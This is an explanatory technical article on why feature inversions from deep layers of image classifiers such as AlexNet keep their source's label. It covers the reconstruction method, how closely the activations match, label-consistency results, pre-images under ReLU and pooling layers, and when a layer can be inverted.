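# Why odd-looking reconstructions from deep layers of image networks keep their source's label

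## What is a feature inversion, and what is odd about those from deep layers?

A feature inversion is an image made to produce almost the same response in a chosen layer of a neural network as another image, the source. Researchers make inversions to learn what a layer keeps of a picture and what it discards. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) inverted several networks that classify photographs. They report that the networks give even "visually odd inversions of deep layers" the same label as their sources. They take this as a sign that deep layers are highly invariant, meaning that they respond alike to pictures that look quite different. On their account, a photograph and a jumble of parts of its subject are equivalent to the deepest layers. However, *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025)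 summarises an experiment in which people named a related kind of image, made from deep layers, with accuracy close to chance.

The odd pictures come from a search that starts from random noise and changes the pixels little by little until the layer's activations, the numbers that the layer produces, come close to those for the source. The search also has a mild preference for smooth images. A related technique, activation maximisation, has no source image to match and instead looks for a picture that activates one unit or class as strongly as possible. Both techniques are fairly old for the field, though *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) notes that generative models have revived interest in inversion. The meaning of "feature inversion" is also starting to change. In *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, Shu (2026) uses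 the name for an estimate that he traces backwards through the network from the selected activations, without searching for a matching image.

### The parts of a convolutional network

AlexNet is a convenient network for explaining the layers because it is small by present standards and Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every stage of it. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and a variant won the 2012 ImageNet contest. AlexNet turns a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, into 1,000 scores, one per class. It has eight layers with learned weights, five convolutional and three fully connected, and a few simple fixed operations between them.

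A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products, so the result is large where the input resembles the filter's pattern. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, which move four pixels at a time. After training, most of them respond to edges of a particular angle and fineness, and others to blobs of colour. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The second layer runs 256 filters over the first layer's maps, so later filters respond to combinations of earlier patterns.

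After each convolution comes a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which computes max(0, *x*). Positive numbers pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero. In three places AlexNet also applies max pooling, which shrinks the maps: it looks at windows of three by three neighbouring values, two steps apart, and keeps only the largest value in each. The motive, as *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) puts it, is to make the activations less sensitive to the precise location of things in the image. (The first two convolutional layers have a normalising step as well, which scales each activation down when other filters respond strongly at the same spot.)

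AlexNet's fifth convolution and its pooling produce 256 six-by-six maps, or 9,216 values, each still tied to a place in the image. The fully connected layers that follow lose this link to location. Each unit in the first of them has a separate weight for every one of the 9,216 values and adds up the weighted values, so its activation can depend on the whole image. The three fully connected layers have 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units. The outputs of the last layer are the logits, or raw class scores. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. This preserves their order, so the label is the class with the largest logit.

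Mahendran and Vedaldi count each of these operations except the softmax as a separate layer, so their copy of AlexNet has twenty layers. Conv1 is the first convolution, relu1 is the ReLU after it, pool5 is the pooling after the fifth convolution, and fc6, fc7 and fc8 are the three fully connected layers. The region of the image that one activation depends on grows from 11 pixels across at conv1 to 163 at conv5, and it covers the full image from fc6 on.

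### The red fox

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted a photograph of a red fox from each layer of AlexNet. The reconstructions from the first few layers are almost exact. Later ones are blurrier, but every layer up to the fully connected ones preserves details of that particular fox and photograph. The oddness begins at fc6, where the reconstructions become compositions of parts similar but not identical to those of the source, and much of the original layout is lost. Even fc8 retains some details of the individual photograph, which Mahendran and Vedaldi had not expected, since its 1,000 numbers are supposed to be only class scores.

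Their earlier paper, *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), showed the same progression and called the reconstructions from all the convolutional layers photographically faithful, though increasingly fuzzy. It opens with five different reconstructions of one source from the 1,000 logits and describes these images as practically equivalent for the network. Other networks behave in a broadly similar way. VGG-VD-16 has many more convolutional layers than AlexNet, and its reconstructions change more gradually, with those from its last three convolutional layers looking much like those from AlexNet's fifth. *Readout Representation* (2025), which uses a different method to reconstruct images from the related VGG19, also finds that reconstructions from the early to middle layers are faithful.

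It is therefore a little misleading to say that the odd images come from "deep convolutional layers". The network as a whole is convolutional, but the oddest images come from its fully connected layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi's examples of visually odd inversions were the fox series and four reconstructions from the last fully connected layer of VGG-M, a close relative of AlexNet. The phrase is technically defensible, because a fully connected layer is equivalent to a convolution whose filters cover the entire input, and the layer table in the 2014 paper lists fc6, fc7 and fc8 as type "cnv". But a reader who takes the phrase at face value will expect conv5 to produce scrambled parts, when its reconstruction is a blurred fox.

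The smaller number of activations in later layers cannot fully explain the break. AlexNet's fifth convolution produces 43,264 activations, and the pooling after it cuts them to 9,216, a steeper reduction than the next one, from 9,216 to the 4,096 of fc6. Yet details of the individual fox survive the pooling, and the scrambling begins only at fc6, which is also where the activations stop being tied to particular places in the image.

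### Pre-images and invariance

The representation of an image *x* at layer *i*, written *F*ᵢ(*x*), is the list of all the activations that the layer produces for it. The pre-image of a representation is the set of all inputs that produce it. *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) points out that in general this set can be empty, contain a single input or fill a whole region of input space. For an inversion it is never empty, because it contains the source image.

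Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, define invariance to match. A network *F* is invariant to a change Δ*x* in the input *x* if

*F*(*x*) = *F*(*x* + Δ*x*).

Another image lies in the pre-image of the source's representation exactly when the layer is invariant to the difference between the two images. Invariance is defined for one input at a time, so a layer's output may stay the same when the fox's ear shifts by ten pixels in one photograph but change sharply with the same shift in another. Behrmann and colleagues also define a looser condition, robustness, which requires only that the two outputs lie within a small distance ε of each other. Most feature inversions are evidence of robustness rather than exact invariance, because the search brings the activations close to the target but seldom matches it exactly.

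Why should a representation have more than one pre-image at all? The ReLU is one reason. Take a unit that computes 2*a* − *b* − 1 from two inputs and then applies max(0, *x*). The inputs (0, 0) give −1 and the inputs (1, 4) give −3, and both come out as zero. For a whole layer with weights *A* and offsets *b*, the inputs *x* that produce a given output *y* = max(0, *Ax* + *b*) are those that satisfy two sets of conditions:

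- for every unit with a positive output, (*Ax* + *b*)ⱼ = *y*ⱼ
- for every unit with output zero, (*Ax* + *b*)ⱼ ≤ 0

Each positive output thus gives one linear equation that the input must satisfy, while a zero only restricts the input to one side of a boundary. Enough independent equations determine the input uniquely. Behrmann and colleagues found that how tightly a layer constrains its input varies from image to image. They studied a small network trained on handwritten digits of 784 pixels, whose first layer has 3,500 units. When a digit left 784 or more units positive, they could assume its pre-image was a single point. With fewer than about 723 positive units, the pre-image was unbounded, and in between they found both bounded and unbounded pre-images.

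Pooling adds to this, because the smaller values in a window can change without effect as long as they stay below the largest. AlexNet's later layers also have too few activations to reflect every small change to the pixels. Layer fc6 has 4,096 activations computed from 150,528 input values, so around a typical image there must be at least 146,432 independent directions in which one can change the pixels slightly and, to a first approximation, leave fc6 unchanged.

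We can't tell from that count how the changes look. They might all be speckle too faint to notice. An inversion helps because it shows one member of the set, or an image very near it. Shu stresses that matching the activations only narrows the result to a class of equivalent images, and that the starting noise, the preference for smoothness and the course of the search determine which one appears.

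### Three nested sets

A label is much coarser than a representation, so it helps to keep the two separate. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three pre-images of the same input *x*. Here *F* is the whole network up to the logits, and *D* is the label, the class with the largest logit.

- The layer pre-image contains every image *x*\* with *F*ᵢ(*x*\*) = *F*ᵢ(*x*).
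- The logit pre-image contains every image with *F*(*x*\*) = *F*(*x*).
- The argmax pre-image contains every image with *D*(*x*\*) = *D*(*x*).

Each set lies inside the next. Everything after layer *i* depends only on that layer's activations, so two images with the same activations there must have the same logits, and therefore the same largest logit. In symbols, layer ⊂ logit ⊂ argmax. The paper's text prints the second sign as ⊃, but its own definitions show that this is a mistake. The reverse inclusions fail in general. For example, with three classes, the logits (9, 4, 1) and (6, 5, 2) differ but both select the first class.

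Likewise, two images with the same activations at conv3 also have the same activations at conv5 and fc7, but the converse doesn't always hold. The set of images that match the source therefore grows or stays the same with depth, so a deep inversion can differ more from its source than a shallow one.

If an image matched its source exactly at fc6, the network would give both the same label, however strange the image looked. Real inversions match only approximately, so their labels could differ. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore fed the reconstructions back into the network and compared the labels.

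Mahendran and Vedaldi compared each reconstruction's label with the one the network gives the source, which may be wrong. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that a single AlexNet's top label is wrong for 40.7% of the images in the 2012 contest's validation set, from which Mahendran and Vedaldi drew the 100 sources for their measurements. If the network labels a leopard as some other cat, a reconstruction passes the test by getting that same wrong label. Another of their test images is a piece of abstract art, which belongs to none of the 1,000 classes. AlexNet must still assign it one of those classes, and a reconstruction is consistent if it gets the same one.

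## How are the images reconstructed, and how often do they keep the label?

Mahendran and Vedaldi start from noise and adjust the image to lower a score. The score falls as the image's activations approach those of the source, and rises when the image has extreme pixel values or abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. This is much like training a network, except that the search changes the image's pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed.

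### The search

The program first runs the source image through the network as far as the chosen layer and stores the activations. The search gets no other information about the source. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Fill an image with random noise, drawing each value independently.
2. Run this image through the network as far as the chosen layer.
3. Compute the score from the mismatch between the two sets of activations and from the pixels themselves.
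4. Work out how the score would change if each pixel value rose slightly.
5. Move every pixel value a little in the direction that lowers the score.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, for 300 rounds in all.

Step 4 uses backpropagation, the standard method for training networks. It applies the chain rule of calculus backward from the score, layer by layer, to the pixels.

The unit from the previous section, which computes 2*a* − *b* − 1 and then applies the ReLU, is small enough to invert by hand. Suppose the source input is (3, 1), which gives an activation of 4, and the search starts at (1, 0), which gives 1. The squared mismatch, as a share of the squared target, is (1 − 4)²/4², or about 0.56. Raising *a* slightly would lower the mismatch at a rate of 0.75, and raising *b* slightly would increase it at a rate of 0.375. The search therefore raises *a* and lowers *b*, each by 0.8 times its rate, and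 reaches (1.6, −0.3), where the activation is 2.5 and the mismatch is 0.14. The next step reaches (1.9, −0.45), with an activation of 3.25 and a mismatch of 0.035. Each step halves the remaining gap in activation, and the search approaches (2.2, −0.6), which gives an activation of exactly 4 but is not the source input.

A different start would have led to a different answer. A search starting at (0, 0) would not have moved, because the ReLU outputs zero there and a slight change to either input leaves it at zero. A real layer has thousands of units, so when one is stuck at zero, others normally still give the search a direction.

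The real search also adapts the size of its steps. For each pixel value, it keeps a running total *G* of recent squared slopes and divides the current slope by (1/η₀ + √*G*), where η₀ is the initial step size. This makes values with steep slopes less likely to overshoot. Each step also carries over nine tenths of the previous movement, which smooths the path. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that 300 rounds were enough for every representation they tried. On an ordinary processor, this took a few seconds for a shallow layer and a few minutes for a deep one.

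### The score

Write *x*₀ for the source and, as before, *F*ᵢ(*x*) for the activations of *x* at layer *i*. The search tries to minimise

*R*(*x*) + *TV*(*x*) + *C* · ℓ(*x*),

where ℓ measures the mismatch in activations, *R* and *TV* are penalties on the pixels, and *C* is a constant that sets how much the mismatch counts. The mismatch is

ℓ(*x*) = ‖*F*ᵢ(*x*) − *F*ᵢ(*x*₀)‖² / ‖*F*ᵢ(*x*₀)‖².

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The division puts ℓ on the same scale at every layer, with 0 for a perfect match and 1 for an image whose activations are all zero.

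*R* is the bounded-range term. Each pixel has three colour values, measured from the average rather than from black, and *R* is the average over all pixels of (length/80)⁶, where 80 is a typical length for a pixel's three values. A pixel of length 40 contributes about 0.016, one of length 80 contributes 1, and one of length 120 contributes more than 11, so the penalty is negligible for ordinary pixels and steep for extreme ones. There is also a hard limit at 160, but Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the soft penalty because many pixels drifted to the extremes with the limit alone.

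*TV*, short for total variation, penalises differences between neighbours. For each pixel and colour, it takes the difference from the pixel on the right and the difference from the pixel below, squares both and adds them. It then averages over the image and divides by a constant that brings the result to around 1 for a typical picture. Squaring makes abrupt changes expensive: a single jump of 40 costs four times as much as the same rise spread over four steps of 10. (Strictly speaking, total variation uses the unsquared size of the change. That version left isolated spikes in the reconstructions, and the squared one removes them at the price of some blur.)

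*R* and *TV* together are a natural image prior, a crude stand-in for requiring the result to look like a photograph. The program also uses a third device, jitter, which is not a separate term in the score. In each round it shifts the image by a random number of pixels before running it through the network, so the image has to match the source's activations from several slightly different positions. The largest shift is one pixel less than a quarter of the spacing between the layer's neighbouring activations, measured in input pixels. For AlexNet this means no shift at conv1, up to three pixels at conv5 and up to seven in the fully connected layers. Jitter is meant to compensate for the coarse sampling in the early layers, and it generally makes the pictures crisper. At the end the program switches the jitter off and runs 50 more rounds with steps a tenth as large, which slightly improves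 the match.

### The constant *C*

All three terms are around 1 for a reasonable image, so *C* roughly sets how much matching counts relative to smoothness. For example, one candidate image might have a mismatch of 0.20 and penalties that add up to 1, while another has a mismatch of 0.10 and penalties of 2. With *C* = 1 their scores are 1.2 and 2.1, and the smoother image is preferred because its score is lower. With *C* = 300 the scores are 61 and 32, so the closer match is preferred.

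Mahendran and Vedaldi used both of these values, and two in between. For AlexNet they set *C* to 300 for the layers up to relu3, 100 up to relu4, 20 up to relu5 and 1 from pool5 onwards. They used the same settings for VGG-M, and a similar schedule that also ends at 1 for VGG-VD-16. The oddest pictures therefore come from the layers where the search could sacrifice the most accuracy in the match for smoothness.

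### How close is the match?

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted their 100 source photographs, none of which were in AlexNet's training data, and averaged the mismatch ℓ for each layer and several values of *C*. With a large enough *C*, this reconstruction error stayed between 10 and 20% at every layer, including the deepest. A small *C* made the match much worse in the early layers but had little or no effect in the deep ones, so they felt free to use *C* = 1 there.

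The match is clearly not accidental, but it is looser than these percentages suggest, because the formula squares the distance. An error of 0.10 means that the distance between the reconstruction's activations and the source's is √0.10, or about 0.32, times the length of the source's list of activations. For an error of 0.20, it is about 0.45 times that length. If the two lists have equal length, an error of 0.10 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, and an error of 0.20 corresponds to 0.90.

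The 2014 paper by Mahendran and Vedaldi gives exact figures for each layer, from an earlier version of the method without jitter. There the constant, λ, multiplies the smoothness penalty and not the mismatch, so a large λ has the same effect as a small *C*. The measure of error is different too. It is the plain distance between the two sets of activations, without squaring, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two different test photographs. These are the averages over 100 images for some of the layers:

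| AlexNet layer | λ = 0.5 | λ = 5 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| conv2 | 12.4% | 20.0% | 39.7% |
| conv3 | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| conv4 | 14.9% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| conv5 | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| pool5 | 16.6% | 15.5% | 19.0% |
| fc6 | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
| fc7 | 12.8% | 15.4% | 17.1% |
| fc8 | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

Making the smoothness penalty a hundred times stronger quadruples the error at conv1 but raises it by only about a third at fc7. This makes sense for conv1 because most of its filters respond to edges, so softening an edge directly changes the activations. The last layer, fc8, is the easiest to match. Even with the strongest smoothing, the distance between the fc8 activations of a reconstruction and its source is less than a tenth of the typical distance between those of two photographs. The published pictures from conv5 onwards use λ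 = 50, so the right-hand column applies to the odd images.

A mismatch of this size apparently matters little in the early and middle layers of VGG19. *Readout Representation* describes an experiment that added noise to the source's activations before inverting them. In the lower layers, the correlation with the original activations could fall as low as 0.3, and the reconstruction still correlated with the source image at 0.9 or better. These layers are so redundant that even a badly damaged target still produces the right picture. The higher layers tolerated less noise, so the result offers little reassurance about the images from fc6 to fc8.

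### Do different starts do equally well?

Because the search only moves downhill, it can get stuck at a poor solution. If some starts ended with a good match and others with a bad one, the variety among reconstructions would partly reflect failed searches and would be weak evidence about the layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore inverted each of 24 images from 24 random starts and computed the standard deviation of the error across the starts. It was about 0.02 or less for every value of *C* except 1. That is small compared with the errors themselves, which were between 0.10 and 0.20, and they conclude that all starts work about equally well outside the very deep layers.

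The exception is a problem because Mahendran and Vedaldi used *C* = 1 for pool5 and the fully connected layers, where the pictures are oddest. Some of the starts for those layers may have produced noticeably worse matches than others. Mahendran and Vedaldi acknowledge that the result does not extend to the very deep layers, and they rely on the labels there instead.

Reconstructions with equal errors need not be similar. Shu ran a search of this kind on ResNet18, a more recent convolutional network, using 16 images, with three starts for each and 2,000 rounds. The activations matched well, with a cosine similarity of 0.958. If the two lists of activations have equal magnitude, that is an error of about 0.08 on Mahendran and Vedaldi's scale. But the reconstructions' pixels had a cosine similarity of only 0.035 with the source's and 0.101 with one another's. For each source, the search had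 found three images with nearly unrelated pixels that ResNet18 represents in much the same way.

### How often does the label survive?

Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced the label comparison to test whether an error of 10 or 20% was small enough to take the pictures seriously. They call the share of reconstructions that keep their source's label "classification consistency", and report that it stays above 0.8 in most cases with the right *C*.

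They plot the shares for each layer of AlexNet and each value of *C*, and describe the pattern as similar to that of the reconstruction error. Shallow layers need a large *C*, because heavy smoothing damages the match and the label is lost as a result. Deep layers keep the label even under much stronger smoothing.

With 1,000 classes, a label picked at random would match the source's about once in a thousand tries. A share of 0.8 is therefore overwhelming evidence that the reconstructions preserve whatever the network uses to choose its label. Still, as many as one reconstruction in five gets a different label, so "the network gives them the source's label" describes only the usual outcome. Some layers may do worse, since the 0.8 figure holds only "in most cases".

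An fc8 reconstruction is optimized to match the 1,000 scores that determine the label, so it keeps its label as long as the same class still scores highest. After conv1 there are nineteen more layers, by Mahendran and Vedaldi's count, and any of them might magnify a small mismatch. So although the fc8 images look strange, their success is less surprising than that of the conv1 images.

The evidence is also rather narrow. The shares are for AlexNet alone. For VGG-M, there are individual examples that pass but no measured rate. The sample is also small. If 80 reconstructions out of 100 pass, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 87%. And "with the right *C*" means that Mahendran and Vedaldi tried several values for each layer and report results from the better ones. Tuning the search this way is fine for showing that strange images with the source's label exist. It would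 matter for a claim about what most of the images that match a source are like, but the test cannot support such a claim anyway, since the search with its penalties visits only a small and unrepresentative part of that set.

### Newer networks

There are few figures for the same test on later networks. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) observes that researchers who reconstruct whole images typically judge the results by eye, and for only a few networks. When they do measure the results, they often measure something other than whether the label is kept, such as pixel similarity.

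The closest thing to a replication comes from privacy research. *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) used Mahendran and Vedaldi's method as a baseline, and none of the baseline's reconstructions from the last stage of the network ResNet-50 got the right label. The paper compared their labels with the true ones rather than with the labels the network gives the sources, but that alone would not explain a score of zero, because the network is usually right about photographs. The method also reached only 13.4% from the first stage of ResNet-50. Mahendran and Vedaldi got almost exact copies of the source from early layers, so the most likely explanation is that the search matched the activations poorly in this set-up. Still, the result shows that whether a reconstruction keeps its source's label depends on how well the search works.

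Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, give the largest set of figures. They reconstructed 10,000 validation photographs, ten for each ImageNet class, from the last layer of three networks that still has a spatial layout. ResNet50 is the oldest of the three, ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and SwinV2 is a transformer, a design that relates patches of the image to one another. There was no search from noise. A diffusion model, which is a generator of realistic pictures, produced each image after training on pairs of photographs and activations. The label test was the same as Mahendran and Vedaldi's, with a more lenient version alongside that asks only whether the source's label is among the reconstruction's top five:

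| Network | Same label | Source's label in top five | Cosine similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% | 87% | 0.40 |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 94% | 0.61 |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 95% | 0.57 |

The shares are similar to AlexNet's or somewhat lower, but the activations match much less closely. A cosine similarity of 0.40 corresponds to an error of about 1.2 on Mahendran and Vedaldi's scale, again for lists of equal length. That is worse than the error of 1 for an image with no activation at all, yet ResNet50 gave 63% of these images the source's label.

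This is probably because the diffusion model draws recognisable pictures. If the source and the reconstruction both show a toucan, any competent network will give them the same label, even if its activations for the two differ in detail. SwinV2 gave matching labels to 65% of the images that Neukirch and colleagues had made from ResNet50's activations, slightly more than ResNet50 itself did. An image can therefore pass the label test while being far from the pre-image, so high label consistency is not enough to show that an inversion worked. For Mahendran and Vedaldi's odd images, that evidence has to come from the measured match in activations.

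A reconstruction can lose its source's label even when the layer still carries that label. Neukirch and colleagues also trained versions of their model on activations averaged over all positions in the image, and only 18 to 23% of those reconstructions kept the label. These networks compute their class scores from the averages alone, so any image that reproduced the averages exactly would keep it. The rate was low because the generated images were far from a match, with cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.18.

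## Why does an image that looks wrong keep its source's label?

The label survives because the later layers of a network receive only the activations of the matched layer, never the image itself. If *G* stands for all the operations between layer *i* and the logits, an exact match *x*\* gives

*F*(*x*\*) = *G*(*F*ᵢ(*x*\*)) = *G*(*F*ᵢ(*x*)) = *F*(*x*),

and so the same label. Training plays no part in this: a network with random weights would also give an exact match its source's label.

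Checking whether an image keeps its label is therefore mainly a test of how closely the activations match. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced it as such a test, but they also treat the kept labels of the odd images as evidence of invariance. The label alone doesn't show invariance, because a pixel-perfect copy of the fox would keep its label too. The evidence for invariance is that an image so unlike the fox can produce nearly the same activations. The label only helps to confirm that the remaining mismatch is too small to matter.

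In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used the source's label to check their model metamers, which are images or sounds made to match a source's activations at one stage of a network, usually without any preference for natural-looking results. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the source's label and its activations at that stage were much closer to the source's than those of randomly paired training examples were to each other. At earlier stages, the metamer's activations generally differed from the source's.

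The match has to cover everything the later layers receive. Residual networks such as ResNet50 have shortcuts that carry activations past a group of layers and add them back afterwards. If a block outputs *a* + max(0, *a* − 10), the second term is zero for both *a* = 2 and *a* = 5, but the outputs are 2 and 5, so matching the second term alone wouldn't guarantee that later layers receive the same input. Feather and colleagues therefore matched residual networks only at points where all the branches have rejoined. For the same reason, the argument doesn't apply to the images that Mahendran and Vedaldi made from part of a layer, such as the central five by five positions.

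### When the match is only approximate

Real searches leave some mismatch, and how much of it a label can survive is easiest to work out for the last layer, which is linear. Let *h* be the 4,096 activations that enter AlexNet's fc8 for the source image. The logit of class *k* is *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ, where *w*ₖ is the list of that class's weights, *b*ₖ is its offset, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If *c* is the source's label and *j* is a rival class, the lead of *c* over *j* is

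(*w*_c − *w*_j) · *h* + *b*_c − *b*_j.

A reconstruction with activations *h* + δ changes this lead by (*w*_c − *w*_j) · δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of that change is at most the product of the two lengths. The label therefore cannot change if, for every rival *j*,

lead over *j* > ‖*w*_c − *w*_j‖ · ‖δ‖.

Suppose the lead over some rival is 6, the weight difference has length 0.5 and the source's activations have length 40. On Mahendran and Vedaldi's squared scale, an error of 0.01 means a distance of √0.01 × 40 = 4. The lead can then fall by at most 0.5 × 4 = 2, so this rival cannot overtake. An error of 0.10 means a distance of about 12.6, so the lead could fall by as much as 6.3, enough for the rival to overtake. The lead is guaranteed to survive only if the distance is below 12, which means an error below 0.09. These numbers are invented, but they show how errors of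 10 to 20%, like those Mahendran and Vedaldi measured, could easily be too large for a guarantee.

Most labels still survived, probably because the condition assumes the worst case. The lead falls by the full 6.3 only if the mismatch points exactly against the weight difference. A mismatch in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically change the lead by only about 0.1, a sixty-fourth as much. Errors in a real search are not random, because the smoothness penalty affects every reconstruction in a similar way, so the true change is probably between 0.1 and 6.3. Some systematic errors do not change the label either. If all the activations came out 32% too weak, the error would be 0.10, but with no offsets every lead would also shrink by 32%, and the lead of 6 would become 4.1.

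The first rival to overtake the winner need not be the runner-up. In the example, the rival that trails by 6 needs a distance of at least 12. Another rival trails by 8, but its weights differ from the winner's by a length of 1, so it needs only 8. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) gives a general formula, in which the distance to the boundary between two classes is the gap between their scores divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. A gradient lists how fast a score changes with each activation. For a linear layer, the gradients are the weights and the formula is exact. For fc6 and earlier layers, the gradients change as the activations change, so the formula is approximate and no longer guarantees a minimum distance. Elsayed and colleagues used it in training to push images further from the boundaries.

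A distance between activations means little by itself. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) notes that rescaling a ReLU network can change such distances without affecting any label. For example, multiplying all the weights and offsets of fc7 by ten and dividing the weights of fc8 by ten makes every distance at fc7 ten times as large but leaves the logits unchanged. The condition above accounts for this, because the weight differences shrink as the distances grow. Mahendran and Vedaldi's error does too, because it is divided by the length of the source's activations.

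### How different inputs come to match

The simplest way for two different inputs to produce the same outputs is through the weights alone. Take a layer of two units with weights (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and no ReLU. For the input (2, 1, 3), the units output 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. For (12, −9, 13), they output 12 − 9 = 3 and −9 + 13 = 4. The inputs differ by (10, −10, 10), and the changes cancel in each unit. Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 1) to an input also leaves the outputs unchanged. These multiples make up the null space of the weights, the set of changes that the layer turns into zero.

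A ReLU can give different inputs the same output even when the weights alone would distinguish them. Without a ReLU, two units that compute *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* determine both inputs. With one, the input (2, 5) gives 7 and −3, which becomes (7, 0), and the input (1, 6) gives 7 and −5, which also becomes (7, 0). So does every other pair that adds up to 7, provided that *a* is no larger than *b*. These pairs form a line that ends at (3.5, 3.5), where the second unit is about to become active, and continues forever in the other direction. Adding a third unit, max(0, *b* − 10), limits the line in that direction too, at (−3, 10). Behrmann and colleagues proved that, in general, the pre-image (the set of inputs that give the same output) is bounded exactly when moving in any direction that leaves the active units' values unchanged eventually activates an inactive unit.

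Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window but not its position, so a window with the values 4, 9 and 1 gives the same output as one with 9, 0 and 3. Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013), in *Signal recovery from Pooling Representations*, call this position the window's switch. If we knew the switches, pooling would just select certain entries from its input, but the layer passes on only the values. At AlexNet's conv5, moving a value by one position corresponds to 16 pixels of the image, so a lost switch can hide a visible shift. Overlap between windows limits these moves, because a value at the edge of one window also counts in the next.

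Matches of this kind can be built on purpose. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits, then worked backwards from chosen class probabilities. At each layer, they computed an input that would give the required output and added a random element of the weights' null space. Unlike the ReLU, their activation function gives a different output for every input, so only the weights allowed different inputs to produce the same result. The resulting images scored at least 0.9 for the chosen digit. Images from a one-layer network still looked a little like digits, but those from two- and six-layer networks looked like pure noise. A different search method produced similar noise for two transformers. Pattichis and colleagues matched only class probabilities, which is a weaker requirement than matching a source's activations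 in a hidden layer.

Behrmann and colleagues give an example of different-looking images that match exactly in a hidden layer. The first layer of their network had 100 ReLU units and took in digit images of 784 pixels. They altered an image of a 3 to look like a 6, and separately to look like a 4, without changing any of the 100 activations. The network therefore has to give all three images the same label.

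### Counting the free directions

With 100 units and 784 pixels, at least 684 independent directions have to be free. The same subtraction works for small changes at any layer of AlexNet, as it did for fc6. The copy that Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, slightly larger than the 224 that Krizhevsky and colleagues state, and this makes 154,587 input values. The last pooling layer, pool5, has 9,216 activations. So at least

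154,587 − 9,216 = 145,371

directions are free there, or 94% of all directions. Every activation that happens to be zero adds to the number, since a silent unit usually doesn't respond to small changes.

However, the count is a poor guide to how odd the reconstructions will look. AlexNet's first pooling layer outputs 96 maps of 27 by 27, or 69,984 values, so at least 84,603 directions are already free there, yet the reconstructions are still close to exact copies. From pool5 to fc6, where the fox breaks up into parts, the minimum share of free directions rises only from 94 to 97%, so the kind of direction that is free must change at fc6. The count also covers only small changes to the image, and a jumble of fox parts differs from the photograph by a large one.

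The last layer of AlexNet discards more, since it turns 4,096 activations into 1,000 logits and so loses at least 3,096 directions. But *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) describes a classifier whose final layer turns 768 features into 1,000 logits. That layer can preserve all the information in the features, and if it does, an image that matches the logits exactly must also match the features.

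### When can a layer be inverted?

Bruna and colleagues showed that a ReLU layer is invertible if and only if, for every possible input, the weights of the active units are enough to determine that input. Having more outputs than inputs doesn't guarantee this, because silent units don't determine the input. With zero offsets, reversing the sign of an input silences every unit that was active, so the units active for *x* and those active for −*x* are two separate groups. Each group needs at least *n* units to determine *n* numbers, so the layer needs at least 2*n* outputs for *n* inputs.

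Two outputs per input can be enough to make a layer invertible. Xie (2026), in *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer*, mentions a layer that outputs both max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*) for every input. It turns (3, −2) into (3, 0) and (0, 2), and subtracting the second pair from the first restores the input. Layers with random weights need many more outputs. For normally distributed weights and no offsets, Xie proved that there is a threshold number of outputs per input. As the layer grows, the probability that it is invertible tends to zero below the threshold and to one above it. The threshold is at least four and less than seven, and numerical estimates put it near 6.7.

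The gap between 2 and 6.7 comes from the worst inputs. A typical input activates about half of the units, so slightly more than two outputs per input dimension would be enough for it. But some inputs activate far fewer. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) describes how to find one for a random layer with 2.1 outputs per input dimension, by averaging the directions of all the weights and taking the opposite direction. When the experimenters blended handwritten digits with this input, the reconstructions were worse for blends that activated too few units.

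AlexNet's first convolution has 290,400 outputs for its 154,587 inputs, or about 1.9 per input, which is fewer than the two that the theorem requires even before any pooling. Its offsets don't help over the whole space, since they hardly affect which units are active when inputs are large enough. The early reconstructions are still nearly perfect, which is possible because the theorem concerns every conceivable input and photographs are only a small part of them. Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU layers*, show that a layer can be invertible on a limited set of inputs and not beyond it. For example, the output of a single unit that computes max(0, *a* + 10) determines *a* exactly for any *a* between −10 and 10, but not for *a* below −10.

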